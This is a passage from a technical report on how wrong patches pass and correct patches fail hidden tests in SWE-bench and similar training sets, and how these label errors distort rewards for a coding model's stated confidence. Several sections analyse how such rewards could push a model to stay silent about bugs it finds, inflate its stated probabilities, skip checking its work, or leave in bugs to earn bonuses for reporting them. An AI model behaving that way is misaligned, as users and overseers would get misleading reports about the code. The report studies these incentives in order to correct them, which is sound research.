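The share of tasks with at least one wrong patch is usually higher than the share of patches that are wrong, because one wrong patch is enough to count a task. The SWE-ABS tests rejected 20% of 11,041 patches, and the rejected patches came from half of the tasks (251 of 500). The UTBoost tests rejected 1% of the same patches, so a low figure can mean that the audit wasn't thorough.

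The definition of "wrong" has the largest effect on the reported rate. In the SWE-smith data, 61% of the patches differ from the gold fix somewhere, 19% differ on a case in the issue, and the reviewer judged 7% to be wrong fixes. An auditor could report any of these three figures for the same patches and tests.

The most credible range is that roughly 8% to 20% of passing patches are wrong when capable agents make an honest attempt at SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues' estimate of 11% is useful because people made the final judgements, but it comes from older agents and a sample of 77. Attack rates instead measure how often wrong code could pass if training pushed a model to look for gaps in the tests.

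### What gets past the tests

Half of the 22 wrong patches that Wang and colleagues identified solved the reported problem but broke something else. Six worked for only some of the inputs the issue covers, three contained harmful unrelated changes, and two had plain coding errors in lines the tests never ran. The SWE-ABS team sorted 100 rejected patches by the kind of mistake and found faulty logic in 47 and incomplete fixes in 35. Wrong data types and boundary errors were much rarer. Rajan's attacks and a few of the SWE-smith sessions also produced patches that work only for the exact values in the tests.

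Agents tend to change too much rather than too little. Of the 77 patches that Wang and colleagues inspected, 27% differed from the gold patch because of an extra change and 5% because of a missing one. Faulty extra changes account for 8 of the 22 wrong patches. A model could use this when assessing its own work, since it can see which of its changes were not requested in the issue.

The simplest reason tests miss such errors is that they never run the affected code. In one Django task, an agent changed how the framework encodes session data in an older format, and the existing decoding function could no longer read the result. The project had a test for this, but in a file that the pull request hadn't touched, so SWE-bench didn't run it. Sometimes tests run the affected code, but with too few kinds of input. One task in seaborn, a plotting library, was to make a curve-fitting function handle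 missing data. The hidden test covers only data with gaps in both the *x* and *y* values, so it passed a patch that raises an error when only *x* has gaps.

Tests can also run the right code but check too little of the result. In a SymPy task, the library wrongly rejected valid coordinates as imaginary when a user switched off automatic evaluation. One agent removed the check for that setting, so the library now accepts imaginary coordinates too. The tests confirm that it accepts the valid coordinates but not that it still rejects imaginary ones. Such gaps seem to let through more wrong patches than code that the tests never run. The SWE-ABS method's first generated tests exposed wrong patches on 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines that still hadn't run raised this to 198, and adding tests against mutants raised it to 251.

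A test can enter the hidden suite without checking the fix. Suppose a pull request adds an argument to a function, and the developers edit an old test only to supply that argument. The edited test fails on the original code, which doesn't accept the argument, and passes on the gold patch, so it qualifies as a fail-to-pass test. But a patch that accepts the argument and ignores it would pass too. Rajan documents a related fault in two tasks from Open-SWE-Traces. Their tests check only unrelated work bundled into the same pull request, so a patch can ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

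Finally, the grading program can be at fault. SWE-bench takes test results from a text log, and its original program sometimes read a test's description as its name. After fixing this, the UTBoost team found 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified that had been marked as passing although they had failed.

### What an honest bug report costs

The pandas patch from the first section passes its tests but ignores the `into` option, which lets the caller choose the type of dictionary that pandas returns. Zhang and colleagues count a passing patch as wrong only if two models label it incorrect and a script confirms a regression, which means that the original code and the gold patch give the same output and the submitted patch gives a different one. So the option worked until this patch broke it. Five of the six distinct passing patches for the task were wrong.

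Suppose the model suspects such a fault and gives its patch a 10% chance of being right. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask for probabilities, so the numbers come from the thinly tested task in the previous section, where such a patch has an 82% chance of passing. The table shows the Brier penalty for honestly stating 10% and for stating 82%, the chance that the patch passes the tests.

| Stated probability | Penalty if the tests pass (82% chance) | Penalty if the tests fail (18% chance) | Expected penalty |
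|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.666 |
| 82% | 0.032 | 0.672 | 0.148 |

Honest reporting lowers the model's reward by 0.518 on average, more than half of the reward for a correct patch. The loss is larger if the model has reproduced the bug and is almost sure that the tests will miss it. If it then states a 2% chance that its patch is correct and the tests pass, the penalty is 0.96, whereas stating 98% would bring almost no penalty.

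A model that states *p*, the chance that its code works, instead of *r*, the chance that the code passes, loses (*r* − *p*)² on average. If the tests never fail correct code, this loss equals *a*²(1 − *p*)², where *a* is the share of wrong patches that pass. Because *a* is squared, a few very weak test suites do more harm than many slightly weak ones with the same average *a*. If every task had the 24% rate estimated above, a model that honestly stated 10% would lose only about 0.05. The average rate is also 24% if 30% of the tasks have tests that pass 80% of wrong patches and the tests for the rest make no errors. A model that recognises the weak suites would then lose an average of 0.16 by honestly stating 10%, about three times as much.

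The formula scores only the probability the model states. A model could write that `into` no longer works and still give a 98% chance that the tests will pass, and a user who understands what that number means would have everything they need. But the reward doesn't encourage the warning, and training may well discourage it. If attempts that mention a bug also tend to state lower probabilities, and the tests keep passing, standard GRPO makes both the warnings and the low probabilities rarer, because it credits every part of an attempt equally.

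The same pressure affects how the model checks its work. If the model finds a fault that the hidden tests would miss and lowers its estimate, it gets less reward than if it had never looked. Checking increases the reward when it finds faults that the tests would catch, so training favours looking for those.

### Would a reward for reproducible bugs remove the penalty?

One remedy is to let the model support its warning with a test that demonstrates the bug. The training program could confirm the warning using Yao and colleagues' rule, under which the model's patch must fail the test, the gold patch must pass it, and the task must require the behaviour being tested. It could then correct the original label, which was a false positive.

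How the program corrects the label affects whether a model gains by reporting a bug that the hidden tests miss. If the model doesn't report the bug and states 98%, its RLCR reward (the label minus the Brier penalty) is almost 1. If it reports the bug and states 2%, and the program changes the label to 0 for both parts of the reward, the total is about 0. This correction removes the penalty for an accurate probability, but it also removes the whole reward for the patch. The model would have earned slightly more, 0.04, by stating an honest 2% without giving any evidence of the bug.

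The program could instead correct only the self-assessment label and leave the patch's reward unchanged. Reporting the bug then earns almost 1, the same as not reporting it. A small bonus for confirmed reports would favor reporting, but it would also reward a patch with a known bug more than a patch without one. A model could learn to leave in a bug that the tests miss and then report it. Subtracting the bonus from the patch's reward removes this incentive, but reporting then earns no more than not reporting again. As long as the program learns about these bugs only from the model, it can't reward reporting more than not reporting without also rewarding reported bugs more than working code.

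An independent check solves this. Suppose stronger tests catch a quarter of the bugs that the original suite misses, which is about the share that Zhang and colleagues' added tests caught in a sample of wrong patches. A model that doesn't report such a bug then has a 75% chance of passing and an expected reward of at most 0.75², or 0.56. If the reward for a patch with a confirmed, self-reported bug is 0.8, reporting the bug is better for the model than staying silent, and writing working code is still better than either. If the check catches only 5% of hidden bugs, the expected reward for silence rises to as much as 0.90, and the reward for a report would have to be between 0.90 and 1.

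The model's reports are also hard to confirm. The model never sees the gold patch, and its test can fail on the gold patch because of a mistake in the test, as happened with 62% of the model-written tests that Rajan could check. A bug that the gold patch shares can't be confirmed. A test that one patch passes and another fails may only reflect a choice that the task leaves open. Yao and colleagues tried a simplified version of their audit that reuses each confirmed test on other patches for the same task, without judging the new failures again. On three benchmarks it rejected 64% of all passing patches, and the full audit agreed with only about half of those rejections.

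Even a perfect check would help only with bugs that the model can demonstrate. A model may have good reason to give a patch a 10% chance of working, such as a vague issue or an unfamiliar module, but be unable to name a fault. It then has no test to submit, and if it honestly reports 10% on a thinly tested task, it still receives a penalty of 0.518.

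## How often do hidden tests fail code that is right?

Hidden tests can reject correct code because a developer writes them to check one particular fix. The developer knows the names of its functions, the wording of its messages and everything else that the pull request changes, but the model sees only the issue, which a user usually wrote before the fix existed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) likewise explains that such tests validate a specific change and don't define a standard that any sound solution could meet. The false-negative rate *b* in the earlier formulas is the share of correct patches that fail the hidden tests.

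### Requirements the model can't see

OpenAI uses the task pylint-4551 as its example of tests that enforce a detail of the implementation. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes, includes a program that draws class diagrams. A user filed an issue asking for this program to read type hints, which are annotations that declare, for example, that a value is a string. The developers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the issue doesn't mention, and the new tests import that function by name. A patch that puts the same logic under another name can draw the right diagrams, but Python stops with an import error while loading the test file, before it runs any of the tests.

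The tests for the SymPy task sympy-18199 reject correct patches for a different reason. They cover three issues, but the task statement contains only one. That issue reports that `nthroot_mod`, which solves equations of the form *xⁿ* = *a* mod *p*, misses the solution 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. The pull request that fixed it also closed two other issues about the same function and made the function work when *p* is not a prime. OpenAI found that models often fix the missing zero correctly and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

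Adding a sentence to the problem statement would fix the SymPy task, because a user could reasonably ask for the missing behaviour. Fixing the pylint task the same way would require revealing part of the developers' solution.

Occasionally the tests are wrong. Flipt is a service for switching software features on and off according to rules, and one of its rules has an "is not one of" operator. When the developers first added the operator, they made it behave exactly like "is one of" and wrote tests that required this behavior. One test checks whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, and it passes only if the code returns false, though the right answer is true. The developers later corrected the mistake, but the SWE-bench Pro task still uses the old tests. A correct patch always fails here, so *b* is 1. The formula for the best stated probability becomes *a*(1 − *p*), which means the model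 should state a lower number the surer it is that its code is right.

Most cases are less dramatic. *PAIChecker*, by Wang, Xu and He (2026), describes an Astropy issue that asks for an error message naming the missing columns. The hidden test accepts only one exact sentence, so a message that names the same columns in other words fails. *SWE-sweep* (2026), which tests whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, requires tests to pass any reasonable fix and allows them to insist on exact wording only where the wording is part of the repository's contract. One of its examples of an unfair test expects every version number to have two parts, so it fails a function that returns (2, 18, 1) for version 2.18.1. Fair tests seem achievable. When four people reviewed 50 of the benchmark's bugs, a majority approved the tests for each bug, and all four approved the tests for 47.

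### OpenAI's audits

When OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, and OpenAI kept the most severe rating. It treated ratings of 2 and 3 as serious, which flagged 38.3% of the tasks for underspecified issues and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other faults and took the 500 Verified tasks from the rest. It thinks it probably discarded too many, since one severe rating out of three was enough to remove a task.

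Even so, the screening missed many unfair tests. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a new review of 138 of the 500 tasks. At least six experienced engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every reported fault. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict about the implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description doesn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

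The 59.4% (82 tasks) applies only to these 138 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 runs, and a capable model will fail most often where the tests are unfair. If the other 362 tasks had no such faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 16.4%.

Other reviewers found lower figures. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved. They judged 14 of them invalid and estimated from this that 5% to 10% of the benchmark is faulty. The PAIChecker team checked all 500 tasks by hand and found a mismatch between the issue and the pull request in 68, or 13.6%. That figure includes 30 tasks in which the pull request was defective or incomplete, which can let wrong code pass as well as fail correct code. The team recorded only one task that required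 an exact wording without stating it, whereas OpenAI's 35.5% amounts to 49 tasks with tests that are too strict. This may be partly because none of the team's 11 kinds of mismatch specifically covers tests that import an unstated name, as in the pylint task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July, after auditing its 731 public tasks. An automated filter compared the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways:

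- Investigator agents explored each repository, ran tests and studied how models had failed. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgement. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
- Five experienced engineers judged each task, forming their own view before they looked at the filter's analysis. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

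OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and it sorts the faults into overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, low-coverage tests and misleading prompts. Low-coverage tests let incomplete fixes pass, so the share of tasks that reject correct code must be lower than 30% by the share in that category. The two reviews differed most on low coverage. The engineers named it as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent review put only 4.1% in that category. The engineers were also more likely to call a task broken and to find several faults in it, and OpenAI considers the agent count conservative. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts miss any faults in those tasks.

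In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 731 of the benchmark's tasks to repair it. In 141 tasks (19%), the main fault was that the tests require behaviour, names or files that the instruction doesn't give. In another 15, the instruction contradicts the tests. Engineers had confirmed a reported fault in only some of the 141, because 94 come from a final pass that added missing details across the whole set.

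In one repaired task, the model must make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications installed on a Mac and use the folder's name when an application's name can't be read. Two agents reported `Sample.app`, but the test requires `Sample` because the gold patch removes the `.app` ending. The repaired instruction mentions the removal. For every repair of this kind, an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The repair counted only if that solution passed the unchanged tests.

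Dan and colleagues looked at 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every model setup they had tried on the old version had failed 18 of them. All the frontier systems now solve 15. The models could evidently write the code and had lacked only a piece of information.

### Error rates in a training set

Training sets get less scrutiny than benchmarks, which people check because companies publish the scores. Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a training set of 2,438 tasks, and could judge the tests for 2,001 of them. They found that 1,091 of these tasks, or 55%, have a test that rejects correct fixes. They counted a task only if a model wrote a reasonable alternative fix that failed the test when they ran it. Claude and GPT models agreed on 963 of these verdicts, and only one of the two model families supported the other 128.

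About half of the verdicts involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for, as in the SymPy task. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth.

The 55% is close to the 61.1% that OpenAI's developers flagged in the original SWE-bench, although one audit ran alternative fixes and the other relied on human ratings. Neither collection had been thoroughly screened for unfair tests. So if a training set's makers checked only that the gold patch passes and the original code fails, about half is a better first guess than the lower rates on SWE-bench Verified.

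Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the missing information had caused the model's failures. One task involves a bug in Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services. Removing a nonexistent permission should raise an error but doesn't. The hidden test also requires the message "No policy is associated with the given resource," which the task statement left out. The small model they used solved this task in none of eight attempts. After they added the message to the task statement, it succeeded in seven of eight. Across 154 repaired tasks, the average rose by 2.1 successes out of eight, while 92 unchanged tasks showed no change when remeasured.

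Part of that rise may come from hints. In one DVC task, the added sentence had to name the function that the test calls, which also showed the model where to make the change. Success on that task also went from zero to seven out of eight. But a model can only benefit from the added requirement if it could already do most of the task.

False negatives are concentrated on tasks that look hard. As noted earlier, 74% of the tasks the small model never solved had an unfair test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Those figures come from a sample of 512 tasks with eight attempts at each. If both model families must agree on the verdict, the figures are 68% and 13%. In the larger pool from which the sample came, the PAIChecker team's human labels give 61% and 21%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model 16 more attempts, with a larger budget, at each task in that pool it had never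 solved. Of the tasks that remained unsolved, 79% had an unfair test, compared with 34% of those the model now solved at least once.

Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions by hand without knowing the verdicts. They agreed that 33 require something that neither the issue nor the repository determines. These included all 8 from never-solved tasks but only 25 of the 37 from sometimes-solved ones. The verdicts on never-solved tasks are therefore more reliable, and the 20% figure for sometimes-solved tasks may be somewhat too high.

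Unlike false negatives, false positives are not concentrated on hard tasks. They make up 26.1% of the small model's passing patches overall, and between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty. Zhang and colleagues could not determine whether another 37.3% of the passing patches were correct. A model trained on these labels would therefore become overconfident in bad patches on both easy and hard tasks, and underconfident in good patches mainly on hard ones.

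### How many correct patches actually fail?

Some correct patches can still pass an unfair test. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI coding tools, lists a score of 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Fable 5. The model therefore failed about 25 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have guessed the missing details or known them from its training data. OpenAI suspects the latter of GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible.

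So the share of tasks with an unfair test can't stand in for *b*. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) likewise points out that the number of tasks whose new tests the SWE-ABS team had to correct, 53, doesn't show how many valid patches those tests would have rejected.

To measure *b* directly, an auditor would need a set of patches already known to be correct. Zhang and colleagues instead regraded attempts that had failed. When they removed the unfair conditions from 20 faulty tasks that the model sometimes solved, 153 of 515 failed attempts (30%) passed. Across all 142 faulty tasks in the sample, 19.5% of the failed attempts passed. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could automatically remove only slightly more than half of the unfair conditions. Some of the newly passing patches may still be wrong, since the remaining tests also miss errors.

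These figures are shares of failing patches, and a share like this rises as a model improves. In the first section's invented table, the tests failed 10% of correct patches and passed 20% of wrong ones.

| Correct patches out of 100 | Correct patches that fail | Wrong patches that fail | Share of failures that are correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 72 | 1% |
| 40 | 4 | 48 | 8% |
| 80 | 8 | 16 | 33% |
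| 95 | 9.5 | 4 | 70% |

The tests are equally good in every row. In nearly all of a weak model's failures, the code is wrong, but in most of the strongest model's failures, the code is right and the label is wrong. False positives, by contrast, make up a smaller share of the passes as the model improves. In self-assessment training on a fixed set of tasks, the failure labels therefore become less reliable as the model gets better at coding.

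In SWE-bench Verified, the PAIChecker team found a mismatch in 14 of the 34 tasks (41.2%) that none of 131 leaderboard agents had solved, but in only 5.7% of the tasks that more than 100 agents had solved. The team warns that this correlation doesn't prove that the mismatches caused the failures.

Repairing the tasks can greatly reduce the error. On SWE-Bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 solves all but four of the 642 tasks (99.4%), so unfair tests can have rejected at most four correct patches from it. This doesn't prove that the remaining tests are fair to every correct patch, because the original fixes were public before the model was trained and it may have memorized some of them.

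### How a model learns to doubt correct code

When tests never pass wrong code, the stated probability that maximizes expected reward is (1 − *b*)*p*, which is below the true chance *p* that the code works. For example, suppose a model working on the pylint task assigns a 95% probability that its patch reads type hints properly, but has only a 5% chance of having chosen the function name and location that the tests import. The patch then has just under a 5% chance of passing. If the model honestly states 95%, it loses about 0.81 in expected reward compared with stating 5%. That is more than the 0.518 it lost by reporting a probable bug on the thinly tested task in the previous section.

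A model can learn this kind of doubt by noticing that a task looks hard, without recognising individual unfair tests. The SWE-Gym rates illustrate this if we assume for simplicity that unfair tests reject every correct patch and that other tests make no errors. A model that is 90% sure of its patch should then state 23% if the task resembles those that were never solved (0.26 × 0.9) and 72% if it resembles those that were sometimes solved (0.8 × 0.9). The 72% is too low, because the model did sometimes pass tasks with unfair tests. Even so, when two patches are equally likely to work, the one for the harder task gets a much lower number.

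These figures are calculations from the label errors. Zhang and colleagues didn't ask the model for probabilities, but they recorded patches and test results, which show what labels it would have received. In another Moto task, the issue is about returning one function's results in pages, but the tests also check for this in a second function that the issue doesn't mention. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 failed only the test for the second function. If the model had stated a 90% chance of success for each of those 30 patches, the Brier penalty would have been 0.81 per patch, compared with 0.01 if it had stated 10%.

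A model that treats a vague issue as a sign of unfair tests would predict test results better and would no longer need to lower its confidence on every hard task. But people often write vague requests in ordinary work too, where no hidden test requires a particular function name. A model that had learned to associate vagueness with failure would tell those users that correct patches will probably not work.

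Such doubt does less damage than false confidence if a person checks the patch, because it wastes a review but lets no bug through. It does more damage if the agent acts on its own estimate, for example by discarding a correct patch and starting again. Frequent false alarms also give users a reason to ignore justified warnings.

### Is it the model's job to guess?

Human developers routinely work with incomplete instructions. They are expected to follow a project's naming style, for example, without being told to in every bug report. If models are held to the same standard, some of the failures described above are the model's own fault, and it should learn to report low confidence in those cases.

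In the blog post *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, benchmark auditor jonathanpgabor argues that a hidden test can be useful even if it checks for something the instructions don't mention. The auditor asked models to write a minimal version of Git, a program for tracking changes to files. GPT-5 mini's version let a user modify files outside the project folder, a serious flaw that the instructions hadn't mentioned. A hidden test for this flaw would be too strict by the usual standards. But if the instructions listed every such requirement, the task would measure only how well a model follows instructions. GPT-5.2-Codex made the same mistake in 75% of runs, so its developers would learn something from such a test.

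In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) expect agents to work out unstated requirements for themselves. Their benchmark records an average of 4.5 such requirements per task, including naming conventions. In one issue, the data tool OpenRefine strips spaces when it imports tab-separated files, and the unstated requirement is that a fix must not change how it handles comma-separated files. Depending on the agent, 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs went wrong mainly because the agent missed such requirements.

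The OpenRefine requirement is fair, since a careful programmer wouldn't change the behaviour of another file format without being asked. But Zhou and colleagues derived their list partly from the pull request, the developers' patch and the tests, none of which the agent sees. Some requirements on the list may be impossible to work out from the issue and the code, and failing those doesn't show a lack of skill.

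Zhang and colleagues count a test as an error if it checks a detail that neither the issue nor the repository provides. They don't count a test that checks something the repository reveals, such as a naming convention. In the pylint task, the tests also import a function named `get_visibility` from the same file, so a model might guess that a new function's name should begin with `get_`. But nothing in the issue or in that pattern indicates that the fix needs a separate function, or that the rest of the name should be `annotation`.

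This distinction is also useful for self-assessment. A model that ignores a convention it could have looked up has done worse work, and a failing label rightly teaches it to be less confident next time. When the information wasn't available, two equally good patches get different labels depending on which one happened to match the developers' choice. Training on those labels can teach the model at most how often its guesses match, which doesn't make it a better judge of its code.

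The line is sometimes hard to apply. An issue in MONAI, a library for medical imaging, reports that a conversion function adds an unwanted dimension to arrays that should have none. It also describes the underlying cause, using a plain integer as the example. The hidden test checks both an integer and an array. One of the two model families argued that the issue concerns only arrays, and the other that a fix which leaves integers broken doesn't resolve the issue. Brand and Denain found that their estimate for SWE-bench Verified also depends on this kind of judgement, and that it moves towards 5% if a model is expected to know conventions familiar to experts on the repository.

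Code that matches one developer's choices may also fall short of maintainers' standards. When METR asked maintainers to review the original human-written patches that their projects had already merged, they approved only 68%. If maintainers disagree this often about accepted work, a test that requires the exact message from one pull request is a poor guide to what they would want from another.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) examined 112 SWE-bench issues that human reviewers had rated as seriously underspecified. The reviewers noted gaps such as missing error messages, unclear expected output and no steps to reproduce the problem. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) lets an agent question a simulated user who has the full description, as developers usually do with a colleague when they can't find out what that colleague wants.

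The training described here doesn't allow clarifying questions, and the model can express this uncertainty only by lowering a single number. A user who reads "10%" can't tell whether it reflects a possible bug or uncertainty about which wording the user would prefer. In the second case, a sentence such as "the error now appears, but I chose the wording of the message" would be more useful, but a reward that compares the number with a test result gives the model no credit for writing it.

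## How often does a test fail because of the machine or chance?

A fair and thorough test can still mislabel a correct patch, because its result also depends on the computer that runs it and the program that reads its output.

A flaky test passes on one run and fails on another with no change to the code. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a failure, found while regrading old SWE-bench Pro patches. On one task, the gold patch crashed in one of three identical runs. Two patches that the benchmark had accepted also failed because of the same crash.

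If the environment is broken, tests fail whether or not the patch is correct. Some hidden tests for Requests, a Python library for web traffic, send files or passwords to the public website httpbin.org. Training programs often block the network so that agents can't look up the original fix. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the tests that use httpbin.org then time out for every patch.

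The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training system in which 6% to 7% of all attempts became invalid through timeouts, meaning that the work or the tests didn't finish within a set limit. The system's disks were about 95% full at busy times, and constant clean-up slowed the containers in which the agents worked. Deleting unneeded files earlier cut the timeout rate to below 1%.

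Errors can also arise after the tests have finished, when a program misreads the log. SWE-bench's original program mistook descriptions for test names because some log entries span two lines. In the log for the task django-13710, one result follows the description "Regression for #9362" instead of the test's name. In their UTBoost audit, Yu and colleagues found such errors in the test lists of 271 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks and 164 of the 300 Lite tasks. Correcting them exposed 64 patches on Lite that had wrongly passed, in addition to the 79 on Verified. Liu and colleagues also found three Verified tasks that even a correct patch can't pass, because the recorded test names don't match the log and a missing test counts as a failure.

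### How common are these faults?

On SWE-bench Verified, chance alone changes very few verdicts. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 recorded evaluations of agents' patches, each three times with four processors and three times with a quarter of one. Only two evaluations, both on the same task, gave mixed results with four processors, and only those two had a different majority verdict with a quarter of a processor.

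Differences between machines mattered more than chance. For 23 evaluations (1.19%), all six new runs gave a different verdict from the original record. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which the new machine couldn't reach. Seven followed a change to the list of required tests. The other seven, all on one Django task, had no known cause and did not recur on a second machine. Rebuilding the containers changed 16 verdicts. Repeated runs on a single machine would therefore have revealed only a small part of the problem.

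Larger figures for randomness usually include variation in the agent's output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that a model's score on SWE-bench Verified varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The agent can write a different patch in each run, whereas Ding and colleagues regraded fixed patches.

Developers often leave out tasks that never run properly. Liu and colleagues exclude 17 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, nine of them because the tests need the network. Epoch AI's page on its own runs of the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists 16 exclusions, though at least one agent had solved 11 of those 16 on other infrastructure.

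New grading programs can be far less reliable. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) describes a home-built one that rejected the gold patch on 23 of 50 SWE-bench tasks, partly because it ran every project with the same test tool, which doesn't work for Django or SymPy. Two competent teams can also get different results on the same tasks. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) found that 6.9% of the tasks in TMax, a collection of about 14,600 command-line tasks, were invalid, mostly because the starting state failed its own check. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* reports that every TMax task set up correctly on Prime Intellect's system.

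Prime Intellect also ran the gold patches of several training sets and dropped the tasks that failed this or related checks. It dropped as few as 1.2% of the tasks in R2E-Gym and as many as 80% in SWE-rebench V2. The SWE-rebench V2 figure was so high in part because the environments for whole languages were broken. Multi-SWE, which covers seven programming languages, lost 53%.

Faults also arise during training on tasks that passed these checks. In a sample of early attempts, the KAT-Coder team found that about 16% contained at least one fault in the container system, such as a timeout. In another 6% to 7% of cases, wrong system settings corrupted the test result and in effect reversed the reward. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm for slow progress and frequent crashes. After the repairs, fewer than 2% of attempts had faults, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. These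 results concern coding rewards, and the team didn't measure what the model said about its code.

Memory limits also affect results. For *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% with strict limits to 0.5% with no limits, and the success rate rose by 6 points. On SWE-bench, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic says time limits can also matter but gives no figures.

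### How small faults add up

One failed test is enough to fail a submission, so rare faults add up. Suppose each of 100 tests fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, independently of the others. Correct code would then fail the suite 9.5% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). For the median SWE-bench task, which has 52 tests, the failure rate would be 5.1%.

Real flakiness is less evenly spread. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) reports on 23 releases of Qiskit Terra, a library for programming quantum computers, with 10,000 test runs for each release. Only 62 of 27,026 tests both passed and failed on the same release. If other projects are similar, most suites rarely fail by chance, while one or two flaky tests make a few suites fail often.

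Chance failures can also come in groups. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in the Context of SAP HANA* (2026), a study of tests for a large database system, describes "global issues" that made many tests fail at once and caused them to be wrongly labelled flaky. Such an outage during training can make all eight attempts at a task fail. The self-assessment reward is then highest for the lowest stated probabilities, as it is when unfair tests reject every attempt.

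### What repeated runs can fix

The simplest precaution is to run the hidden tests on the gold patch several times before admitting a task. *SWE-sweep* runs them ten times and excludes the bug if any test fails. Each task needs this check only once. The SWE-bench Verified runs by Ding and colleagues took about 21 seconds each. At that speed, ten runs for every task in SWE-rebench V2 would take about 1,900 container-hours.

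Ten runs reliably catch only the most unstable test suites. A suite that fails 9.5% of the time still passes ten runs in a row 37% of the time, and one that fails 1% of the time does so 90% of the time. It also matters that all ten runs must pass, because a suite that fails half the time would almost always pass at least once in ten attempts. Prime Intellect retried failures up to ten times to distinguish unstable tasks from permanently broken ones, then ran separate rounds of checks to find the unstable ones.

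A gold-patch check can't detect an environment that works only for the gold patch. Some grading programs work offline with a stored copy of the packages that the gold patch needs. Ding and colleagues rebuilt such a store for 11 tasks, chosen because the gold patch changes a package version. The gold patch passed on all 11, but 6 of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted now failed. On one Flipt task, patches from three models failed because they used releases of a package that the store didn't contain. All six passed once Ding and colleagues supplied the missing packages. These failures are a good reason to test a grading setup on several accepted solutions, though 6 in 15 is not an estimate of how often they happen, since the tasks were hand-picked.

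During training, the grading program can re-run failures, and the rule for combining the results matters a great deal. The table compares five rules for correct code that fails 9.5% of the time by chance and for code with a real intermittent bug, such as a timing error, that appears in half of all runs. (For the buggy code, it ignores other chance failures.)

| Rule | Correct code fails | Code with the bug passes |
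|---|---|---|
| One run decides | 9.5% | 50% |
| Any pass in three runs is enough | under 0.1% | 87.5% |
| At least two of three runs must pass | 2.5% | 50% |
| All three runs must pass | 26% | 12.5% |
| After a failure, the failed test must pass ten more times | under 0.1% | 50% |

Counting a test as passed if it passes in any of three runs nearly eliminates chance failures, but it also gives code with an intermittent bug three chances to pass. A self-assessment reward would then teach the model to be confident in code that fails half the time.

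The last rule protects correct code equally well without making the bug easier to miss, because correct code that fails once in 1,000 runs will almost certainly pass ten times in a row, while the buggy code almost certainly won't. It also needs fewer runs, since the program can stop at the first repeated failure. In the first section's table, 52 of 100 patches fail. If nearly all of them fail every time, this rule needs about 150 runs, and the any-pass rule needs about 200.

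The rule assumes that chance failures are spread thinly over many tests. If a single bad test causes the whole 9.5%, correct code still fails about 6% of the time, and dropping that test is better. The re-runs must also reproduce the original conditions. *Evaluating Shaker for Flaky Test Detection in Python Projects* (2026) points out that if a test's result depends on its neighbours, it can't change when the test runs alone, so the program should repeat the whole suite and check that test's result. A fault may also outlast several re-runs. Among 35,634 unstable builds in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (2026), 29% needed more than one re-run before the result changed, and some needed 20. Repeating the tests later or on another machine helps with outages.

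Dropping unstable tests removes little coverage if they are as rare as in Qiskit Terra, but the loss is concentrated in certain kinds of software. Most of the 56 tasks that Prime Intellect removed from R2E-Gym had tests for aiohttp and Tornado, two networking libraries, and these tests depend on timing or the network. A model trained on the remaining tasks gets less practice at judging code that is especially prone to intermittent bugs.

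### When is a timeout a fair failure?

Evaluations commonly count a missing result as a failure. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on faster training, does so for missing test results and agent timeouts on SWE-bench Verified. In training, this rule makes the model learn from machine faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) notes that a program can retry or discard a lost session, but a model learns from a false zero as if it were a real outcome. The alternative is to give attempts affected by machine faults no label and leave them out of both rewards.

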